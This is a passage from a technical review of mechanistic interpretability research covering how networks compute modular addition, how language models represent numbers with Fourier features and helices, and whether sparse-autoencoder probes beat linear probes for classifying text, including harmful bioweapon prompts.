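For 8 + 2 mod 12, −cos(180°) = 1, so this term supports the right answer exactly where the pizza algorithm contributes nothing. Zhong and colleagues had already found a term of the same form, produced by extra circles in the embeddings, which they called "accompanying pizzas". They concluded that these circles played no significant role in their network's final predictions.

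Such a term can make a pizza's logits look almost exactly like a clock's. Suppose the term has a weight of 0.42 relative to the pizza term, and let x = w(a−b). The combined factor is then |cos(x/2)| − 0.42 cos(x), which stays between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, while the pizza factor alone ranges from 0 to 1. The clock formula would explain 99% of the variance in these logits, up from 81% without the extra term. The 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues reported therefore does not show that their network was a clock.

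### The same disc in both networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, returned to the individual neurons. They trained transformers and plain MLP networks with one to four layers and fitted formulas to each neuron's input, before the ReLU. In the first layer of every architecture, one simple formula fitted most neurons well:

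cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + θ)

This has degree 1, because it contains no product of a wave in a and a wave in b. In the transformers, such products first appeared in later layers.

This result and the degree-2 polynomial fits by Nanda and colleagues can both be right about the same neuron. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's output, after the ReLU, and the ReLU itself creates products. If a neuron's input is cos(wa) + cos(wb), a polynomial of degree 2 explains about 99% of the variance in its output. The degree-2 fit therefore does not show that attention had already multiplied the numbers, as the clock requires. Nanda and colleagues did have separate evidence for this, because two of their four attention heads approximately computed polynomials of degree 2.

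Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, then analysed all the neurons with the same frequency as a group. For each of the 3,481 pairs of numbers mod 59, they recorded the inputs to the whole group, which gave one point per pair. They did this for two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one as a pizza and one as a clock, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same filled disc.

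Some algebra explains the disc. If a neuron has the same phase for both numbers, its input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos(φ) − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin(φ)

Neurons with different phases look different when studied one at a time, but each is a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of the two numbers' vectors, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. The 99% figure is also consistent with the clock, which would need only two components as well. The shape of the points counts against the clock, because a clock's points would all lie on a circle, while a pizza's fill the inside.

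If a neuron's phases for the two numbers are independent, the group needs four components and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this shape in networks without attention that receive the two vectors side by side. They proved that, under some assumptions about the phases, neurons of the simple form produce a disc or a torus and never the clock's circle. They also argued from their experiments that the clock does not arise in practice.

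These experiments covered 703 networks of each type. In networks with either kind of attention, most neurons were most active when a and b were nearly equal, a sign of matching phases. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured how far apart the network types were in their distributions of where neurons peaked, with 0 meaning identical. The distance was 0.02 to 0.03 between the two types with attention, and 0.17 to 0.21 between each of them and the side-by-side networks.

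They are less categorical about this in their appendices. They recomputed Zhong and colleagues' two metrics, distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity, on every combination of a, b and c, and the two kinds of attention overlapped on both. But the same type of distance between them was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference in their table. They also conclude in the appendix that both kinds of transformer are far from simply adding the vectors, although in the main text they describe them as nearly the same as networks that do exactly that.

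In another appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also contain a degree-2 term. Attention therefore does some multiplication, and they describe it as a weak nonlinearity. This could explain why the gradients still differ, although they don't test this.

The verdicts were opposite in large part because the analyses examined different things. Gradients and logits reflect the whole network, including small product terms and the way several frequencies combine. Principal component analysis of a group of neurons shows what accounts for most of the variance at one stage, and can miss something small that affects the gradients.

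The disc is strong evidence against a pure clock, because it appeared in the network that Zhong and colleagues had offered as an example of one, but it does not show that the two networks are the same. The evidence best fits an account in which both networks mainly add vectors before the first ReLU and ordinary attention contributes a limited amount of multiplication. It is less clear how far this holds for Nanda and colleagues' original network, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues worked only with p = 59.

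*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still uses the older description, summarising the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition. That summary is broad enough to cover the pizza algorithm too, since that algorithm's output step relies on one of the same identities.

### How training selects the frequencies

At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues measured their network's loss with only the five frequencies kept in the logits, and its loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them raised the loss on the training pairs more and more, even though the loss on new pairs hardly changed.

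The network had therefore built most of the general solution before its performance on new pairs suddenly improved. The improvement came between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the rest of the memorised solution. Networks trained without weight decay or some other form of regularisation did not grok.

None of this explains why the network learned frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the selection in a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, trained on addition mod 23. At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. They prove that these frequencies compete within each neuron. A frequency does best if it starts out large and its input and output phases are already close to the pattern they have after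 training. It then grows exponentially faster than the others until it dominates the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

Each neuron in the trained network had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies that exist mod 23. The output phase was twice the input phase, and the phases were spread evenly around the circle, as Yip and colleagues had found in transformers with constant attention.

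He and colleagues also describe what the neurons compute together as a "flawed indicator function" for the right answer. The flaw is easy to see if the neurons square their inputs, as in most of their theory. Averaging over all the phases φ gives

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² × cos(wc + 2φ) → ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

Summing this over all the frequencies produces a peak at the right answer and peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 8 + 6 mod 23, the highest peak would be at 14, with smaller ones at 16 and 12. The extra peaks cancel in Gromov's solution because his neurons have independent phases for the two numbers.

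This account cannot settle the dispute over the clock algorithm. The network that He and colleagues studied adds the vectors for the two numbers before they reach the neurons, so it performs the first step of the pizza algorithm by design. Showing how attention might learn to multiply the vectors would require a similar analysis of a transformer.

The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency, which would be 29 for addition mod 59. Adding learned embeddings or more layers reduced this to a small number, though they do not know why. They proved that a small number can be enough. By their formula, for addition mod 113, six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of scoring the right answer above every wrong one by more than a tenth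 of the right answer's score.

### Permutations: representations or cosets

Modular addition is one example of what mathematicians call a group. Another consists of the permutations of a list, where combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks learn both tasks with a generalised version of the clock, using group representations. A representation R assigns a matrix to every element of the group, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

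R(a)R(b) = R(ab)

For modular addition, R(a) can be a rotation by the angle wa, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. The sum of the diagonal entries of R(a)R(b)R(c)⁻¹ can serve as the score for a possible answer c. For rotations, this sum is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the clock's logit. For permutations, the matrices are larger, but the score is still highest at the right answer.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues reached a different conclusion about permutations in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team trained networks under the same conditions but found circuits based on cosets instead. One coset, for example, contains every permutation that moves the first item to third place. Whether doing b and then a has this effect depends only on where b moves the first item and whether a moves an item from there to third place.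 By checking several cosets, a network can narrow the possible answers down to one.

These two explanations are hard to separate because they share much of their mathematics. In one representation, each permutation is a grid of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation moves item j to place i. A single entry of the grid shows whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset, so a neuron that detects this coset will also look as if it has learned part of the representation. Activations concentrated on a few representations are therefore compatible with both explanations, much as the five frequencies were compatible with both the clock and the pizza.

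McCracken and colleagues favor the coset explanation and say that Stander and colleagues refuted the claim that networks use representations for every group. In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross proposed and formally checked a unified account of these networks in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Gross also worked with Yip on explaining the pizza algorithm in terms of integrals.

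McCracken and colleagues extend the coset explanation to modular addition through the Chinese remainder theorem, which solves one large problem by combining smaller ones. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and only 10 is on both.

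A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller divisors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie next to one another on the circle for a given frequency. Each first-layer neuron is active on one such set, and combining several frequencies gives the right answer the highest score. They argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of this more general procedure.

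The definition is so broad that it partly guarantees the agreement. A single wave is positive on one stretch of its circle, so almost any neuron with a wave as its input will be active on an approximate coset. Networks trained on addition mod 66 provided a better test, because 66 is divisible by 2, 3 and 11 and the group therefore has exact cosets. These networks used the frequencies that correspond to exact cosets more often than others, which the definition did not require. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but have not tested the groups between modular addition and full sets of permutations.

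## Numbers in language models: Fourier spectra, probes and interventions, from 2024

Since 2024, researchers have found Fourier features in almost every language model they have examined, with the same few periods each time. Fourier transforms, probes and patching all support this finding. The reason for these features is less obvious than in networks trained on modular addition, where placing numbers on circles suits a task that wraps around. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, and language models learn about numbers mostly from text. Researchers disagree about what can be concluded from a spike in a Fourier spectrum, because simple counts of how often each number occurs in text have the same spikes.

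### Spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on problems such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers at most 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of new problems correctly. The Fourier spectrum of the number-token embeddings had spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other pretrained models had similar spikes.

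The simplest explanation for all four spikes is that the embeddings encode something about a number's last digit. Any quantity that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers, and its spectrum can contain only the periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, so the spikes are not separate discoveries.

The same periods appeared in what the attention and MLP layers add to the logits. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all the even numbers, including the answer, 108. Waves with long periods raised the logits of numbers near 108, and waves with short periods distinguished 108 from its neighbours. To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones from the layers' outputs. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

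| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fitted this account. With long waves removed from the MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. With short waves removed from attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its last digit. The bottom row complicates this slightly. Removing the short waves from the MLP layers lowered accuracy by less than 2 points when attention still had them, but by 51 points when it didn't. The MLP layers therefore seem to act as a partial backup.

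A copy of GPT-2 XL trained on the addition problems from random weights reached 94.4% accuracy. Its wrong answers were often off by one, and its Fourier spectrum had no spikes. GPT-2 small reached 54.0% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs that started with pretrained embeddings and kept them fixed. Pretrained embeddings therefore contain something useful for addition, but this experiment doesn't show whether it is the Fourier features, because the model received the entire embeddings.

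Zhou and colleagues also reported that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a sum wrong, the error was almost always a multiple of 10. They took this as a hint of Fourier features in models whose activations they couldn't see. The evidence is weak, because a mistake in the tens column of ordinary column-by-column addition produces the same kind of error.

### Fitting a helix and patching it in

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that had no extra training on arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, on which the models' accuracy ranged from 77% to 98%. Besides the periodic pattern, they found that one main direction in the activations rose almost linearly with the number. They combined the two in a formula for the activation on a number a:

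h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets hold nine functions of a, and the matrix C assigns each one a direction in the activation space. A line and one circle make a helix, so they called the whole structure a generalised helix. For a = 37, the angles are 180° on the period-2 circle, 144° on the period-5 circle, 252° on the period-10 circle and 133° on the period-100 circle. On the period-10 circle, 28 is at 288°, and adding it to 37 gives 540°. This is equivalent to 180°, the angle for any number ending in 5, including the sum, 65.

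To fit C, they reduced the activations to their 100 main directions and used linear regression. They then tested the fit by patching. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation on that number with the formula's value for a, and measured how far the logit of the correct answer to a + b rose. These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer:

| What they patched in | Rise in logit |
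|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The activation's first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real activation and beat the top nine principal components, which keep the most variance that nine directions can. It also worked on numbers left out of the fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

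The helix did worse than the principal components on three other tasks: dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The models probably represent something about numbers that the formula leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that a helix for the sum, a + b, fitted the activations at the end of the prompt, and they concluded that the models use the clock algorithm. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the pizza algorithm also ends with the angle for a + b, so finding this angle can't distinguish the two. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect, and they think this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

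The spectrum was sensitive to small choices. When Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for 360 numbers, they found a clear spike at period 2. With 361 numbers the spike was absent, because the transform of an odd number of points has no component with a period of exactly 2. They kept period 2 in their analysis because patching showed that it mattered.

### Probes for digits and for waves

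Probes don't require anyone to choose the periods from a spectrum. Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) showed that a probe can recover a number's digits with high accuracy, according to Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. Štefánik and colleagues built a probe that learns its own waves. It gives each candidate number n the score

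score(n) = Σ uⱼ · Aⱼ sin(φⱼ + fⱼn)

The probe computes the weights u from the activation with a linear map, and training sets the size A, phase φ and frequency f of each wave. It was trained on six models processing ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking, then tested on numbers it had not seen. It was right more than 90% of the time at most layers, and most of the failures were in the first and last layers. Probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary text, but those trained on ordinary text worked on both.

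They also compared the embeddings of eight models and found that all shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff that gave perfect agreement, so that agreement is partly a result of the choice. Agreement was much lower for random word pieces at the same cutoff.

Different methods of reading the activations disagreed about when the answer appears. Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to a middle layer as if it were the last. Between layers 20 and 30 of GPT-2 XL, it usually gave a number within 10 of the answer but not the answer itself, so they described the model as refining an estimate. Štefánik and colleagues, using probes on other models, recovered exact sums from earlier layers than this description implies. Both observations can be right, because the logit lens detects only information already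 in a form the output weights can decode, while a probe can detect it in other forms.

Štefánik and colleagues found a similar conflict for numbers that span several tokens. From the last token of such a number, the wave probe recovered the piece just before it 99% of the time. The tuned lens, which learns to translate a layer's activation into the model's final prediction, recovered pieces from at most two tokens back and was right only about half the time. They attribute this to the tuned lens. The lens was also not trained to recover earlier pieces, since a model that has just read a piece of a number seldom needs to predict it again.

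Finally, they took multiplication and division problems that models had got wrong and pushed the activations towards the pattern the probe associated with the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and up to 42% of the division errors. These figures are best cases, because the researchers picked the intervention strength that worked best at each layer, but the corrections show that the pattern can affect the output.

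### Many rules or one algorithm?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons apply simple rules and no general algorithm combines them. They describe one neuron with two rules, one for results that match the pattern 005 and the other for results from 4 to 6. Its output favours tokens such as "5", "05" and "005".

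This account need not conflict with the helix, because a rule and a wave can describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 5 has a period of 10. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found clear examples among 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. Each neuron in this layer multiplies two signals. On questions about the time of day, one of the 28 follows a rule about remainders: its first signal is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The same neuron also writes to the circle with period 5, where the outputs of several such neurons add up to a vector pointing at the correct remainder.

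Setting the 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer) to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. This layer, at least, is more organised than "bag" implies. The rules about ranges, such as 4 to 6, fit the short waves less well but match the estimates of size that Zhou and colleagues attributed to long ones.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) described the same division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the sum, and another computed its last digit with features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Those features are both lookup rules and functions with a period of 10. The accounts agree that models combine a rough size with exact remainders. They differ on whether to call the combination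 an algorithm, and the answer may vary between models.

### A spike in the word counts

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raised doubts about the method used by Zhou and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the later study. It represented each number from 0 to 999 by its frequency in a large collection of web text. The spectrum of these counts, computed without any network, had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

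They then trained several networks with up to about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested each with a linear probe for n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. All the networks had the spikes. The table gives the probe's score for n mod 10 as Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| What they probed | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network with linear attention | 78 |
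| word2vec, an older method for making word vectors | 29 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | About 0 |
| Word counts alone | About 0 |

The LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer. The two networks used different training procedures, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but a transformer trained with the LSTM's procedure still scored 72.

Changing the training text had the same selective effect. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to the overall counts, the transformer's spikes remained but its κ fell to chance. When they instead swapped in runs of numbers from other documents, which no longer fitted the surrounding words, κ was 29. The spikes therefore depend only on the overall counts, while how readable the last digit is depends on how numbers are used.

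### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved that a spike at period T is necessary for a linear probe to recover n mod T, but not sufficient. A small example shows why it isn't sufficient. Write n as r + 10m, where r is the last digit and m is what comes before it, and suppose a network represents n by the single number

e(n) = r + m

Then e(n) is 10 for 37 (7 + 3), 46 (6 + 4) and 55 (5 + 5), so a probe cannot determine from a 10 whether the last digit was 7, 6 or 5. For the numbers from 0 to 999, e(n) takes only 109 different values. A probe predicts one last digit for each value, and at most one number with that value has that last digit. The probe can therefore be right about at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers, or 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

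The spectrum still has a spike at period 10, with about 100 times the power of neighbouring frequencies, because on average e(n) rises by exactly 1 from each last digit to the next and this pattern repeats every ten numbers. The spike depends on differences between the averages for each last digit, but a probe works only if numbers that share a last digit are also close together. Here the last digit contributes a variance of 8.25 and m contributes 833, so the spread within each digit is too large for a probe to tell the digits apart.

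Their own proof uses e(n) = Ar + Bm, with B more than T − 1 times as large as A. Every number then has its own value, in the usual order, so the last digits along the line repeat from 0 to 9. A linear probe for ten classes can only cut the line into ten stretches, and each long stretch contains every digit about equally often. The limit is again 10.9% for 1,000 numbers. A nonlinear probe could recover the last digit in this version, but no probe could in the simpler example.

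A spike is necessary for logistic regression, the linear probe that Fu and colleagues used, to beat chance, but not for every linear classifier. If there is no power at period T or its harmonics, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, so logistic regression does best by ignoring the embedding and scores at chance. Other linear classifiers can still use differences in how the values are spread. Suppose four even numbers have the values −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd numbers all have the value 0. Both groups average 0, so there is no spike at period 2, but a cut at 0.5 sorts seven of the eight correctly.

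In the LSTM, as in the example, the periodic signal lay along directions in which numbers with the same last digit differ greatly. Its highest ratio of between-digit to within-digit variance was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward as the residual stream does in a transformer, raised the LSTM's κ from chance to 39 for n mod 10 and 85 for n mod 2.

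Fu and colleagues say their result makes it unreliable to infer modular structure from a spectrum, and they cite Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition and Zhou and colleagues' paper as examples of this inference. The warning is right, but neither study relied on spectra alone. Both also removed frequencies and measured how much worse the models performed, an effect that counts of numbers in text could never explain. Fu and colleagues also report that pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters pass the probe test almost perfectly for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The earlier conclusion about these models therefore still holds, and it now has better evidence than the spikes in their spectra.

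A linear probe can score low even when the information is present. The transformer scored 85 for n mod 10 but only 64 for n mod 5, although the last digit of a number determines its remainder when divided by 5. To get n mod 5 right, the probe has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 in the same class, and their representations may lie far apart.

Training on addition alone also produced remainders that probes could read, but only when numbers took several tokens. With three digits per token, each token of the answer is a sum mod 1,000, and the networks learned remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number fitted into one token, the probes stayed near chance and the spectrum varied from run to run. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues, who found no spikes in the GPT-2 XL they trained from random weights, where each number also took one token. Addition in base 15 instead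 produced remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15.

### Weekdays, months and base-10 sums

Days of the week repeat in a cycle, so modular addition seems a natural way for a language model to calculate with them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one direction. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, in calendar order. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that require modular addition of days or months.

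Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for an ordinary sum, and then converting 14 to February. It does not turn August six steps around the circle of months, which would be the obvious interpretation.

They located the step with distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues had used to find misleading directions. Patching a few directions at the end of the prompt could change the starting month if done just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer if done just after it. With circular probes, they found the months' circle on the word "August" at every layer, but couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25.

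Patching between tasks gave stronger evidence. Copying the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made it answer 14, or occasionally 114. Patches from month questions into sums gave the expected answer in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and never made the model more likely to name a month. Nobody had trained the directions to work across tasks, so the search for them could not by itself have produced this agreement.

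The strongest evidence comes from questions with the same answer but different sums. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, and a circle with 12 positions would represent them identically, but the patched model gave different numbers for them. Even on questions the model had originally got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patched model gave the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

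Feucht and colleagues confirmed this with probes trained only on ordinary addition. For each period T, two linear probes learned to read the sine and cosine of the sum, and the periods that worked were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To steer the model towards another sum n′, they reset the angle on each circle to

θ = 360° × n′/T

For example, "four months after March" has the sum 7, and setting the angles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Steering moved the answers to the intended months, days and hours, but it required enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that these features may not fully override the rest of the computation. The patching results are better evidence because they did not need this enlargement.

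### Do the two findings conflict?

The circles and the base-10 sum mostly describe different stages. The circle on "August" represents the starting month, and the model computes the sum from it. Intervening on the circle doesn't show whether the model then rotates or adds. If a patch moves "August" to October's place on the circle in "six months after August", the model will answer "April" whether it turns six steps around the circle or adds 6 and 10 to get 16. Engels and colleagues could therefore be right that the circles affect the answer, even if no rotation takes place.

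The findings conflict if the claim is that the model does the addition itself on a circle of 7 or 12 positions. The evidence is against that for Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and only questions that add a number of steps, and they don't claim that Mistral 7B works the same way.

Engels and colleagues had also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because phrases for early or late in the day moved a weekday's activation towards the neighbouring day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far as clock times did.

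They then tested whether the model uses this movement. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but not in positions between the days on the circle.

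Stating uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. As the wording moved from "always" to "sometimes", activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle.

Steering around the circle gives different results at different layers. An earlier study by Daniel Wurgaft and others steered Llama near the output and found that the predictions changed smoothly from day to day. Gupta and colleagues also saw smooth changes at layer 28, but at layer 2 the predictions barely moved near each day and then changed quickly between days. A late intervention acts almost directly on the output, but after an early one, the remaining layers can move an in-between activation towards one day or the other. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the circle as seven separate states. They are more cautious about how far the stepwise changes alone support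 this description, because researchers don't yet know what causes such flat regions, and because days of the week, unlike colours, are already discrete.

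## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes, from 2024

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to discover the circles of weekdays. Since 2024, several groups have asked whether SAE latents also help when researchers already know what they want to detect, such as harmful intent in a user's request. The rival method is a linear probe on the raw activation h, often called a dense probe because it can use every dimension. An SAE probe is also a linear classifier, but it usually works from a small number of latents, z:

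dense probe: score = w·h + c

SAE probe: score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₖzₖ + c

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so researchers did not expect SAE probes to outperform linear probes when they had plenty of training examples that resembled the test examples. They hoped for an advantage on unfamiliar data. In a March 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain this hope by dividing what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise holds only for the training examples, and enough data removes it. A spurious correlation also holds for new examples from the same source, but not elsewhere. For instance, if all the questions in a dataset are harmless, a probe can learn to treat a question mark as a sign of harmlessness, which would mislead it on harmful questions from another source.

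If SAE latents are the model's own concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should use latents for things like danger or violence. It should be unable to use the faint traces of formatting that a dense probe can pick up from thousands of dimensions, so it should generalise better.

### Bioweapon prompts

The first results were mildly encouraging. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on other synthetic sets and on one they call the "human" dataset. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments described at a lab meeting.

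The outcome depended on how the probes combined the tokens of a prompt. Some used only the last token's latents, while others used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, SAE probes did about as well as dense probes on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. On the human dataset, the last token worked better than max-pooling, and in Claude 3 Sonnet the raw activations slightly beat the latents.

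The SAE probe's clearest advantage over the dense probe came on prompts that Bricken and colleagues had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The SAE probe scored 0.96 and the dense probe 0.90. The comparison favored the SAE, because 90% of its training data was about biology, the topic of the prompts.

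### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one statement follows from another. Their main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

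To build an SAE probe, they compared each latent's average activation on the two classes, kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They wanted to know what this would add for someone who already had ordinary methods. They called their procedure the "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is a method:

1. Train five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and try ten settings for each.
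2. Pick the classifier with the highest AUC on validation data, then record its AUC on separate test data.
3. Add SAE probes to the candidates and pick again.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

The procedure chooses among SAE probes without using the test data. A researcher who trained probes on dozens of SAEs and reported whichever did best on the test data would make SAEs look good by luck.

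In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test performance because validation scores are noisy. For example, if an SAE probe beats a dense probe by 0.91 to 0.90 on the validation data but scores 0.88 against 0.90 on the test data, adding it to the quiver lowers the test score by 0.02.

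Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label. With few examples or unbalanced classes, the procedure picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but these probes gave no meaningful improvement on average. Wrong labels would also have corrupted the validation data, so for that condition they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that the SAE probe did no better.

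A smaller test had a similar result. The forum post *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)* reports that, for two Pythia models, SAE encodings worked less well than the original activations for classifying reviews as positive or negative.

### Living rooms in French

The fourth difficult condition was covariate shift, a direct test of the main hope. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight ordinary datasets and tested them on altered versions. They translated some texts, changed the spelling of names, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and used existing "extreme" test sets for grammar and logical entailment. Logistic regression on the raw activations generalised better overall than the SAE probe.

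They looked for the cause in a task that asked whether an English text contained the phrase "living room". One latent had an AUC of 0.99 on the original texts but only 0.64 after translation into French. They translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French. The latent's label, "mentions of living rooms", was sensible but broader than what the latent represented.

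Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the failure. One language model described the eight main latents for a task, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for entailment, much less than the shift had lowered it. For a third task, recognising politicians, they report a rise of 0.077 but conclude that the probe needs all eight latents, which would make sense only if the AUC had fallen. In the two clear cases, most of the failure came from relevant latents that did not generalise to the new data.

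This seems to conflict with the Anthropic result, where the SAE probe generalized better to translated text. The Anthropic SAE was trained on far more text on the topic, and its classifier could use many latents across the whole prompt. A prompt about pathogens contains many clues, and some of the latents for those clues may work in several languages even if others don't.

### Pooling over tokens

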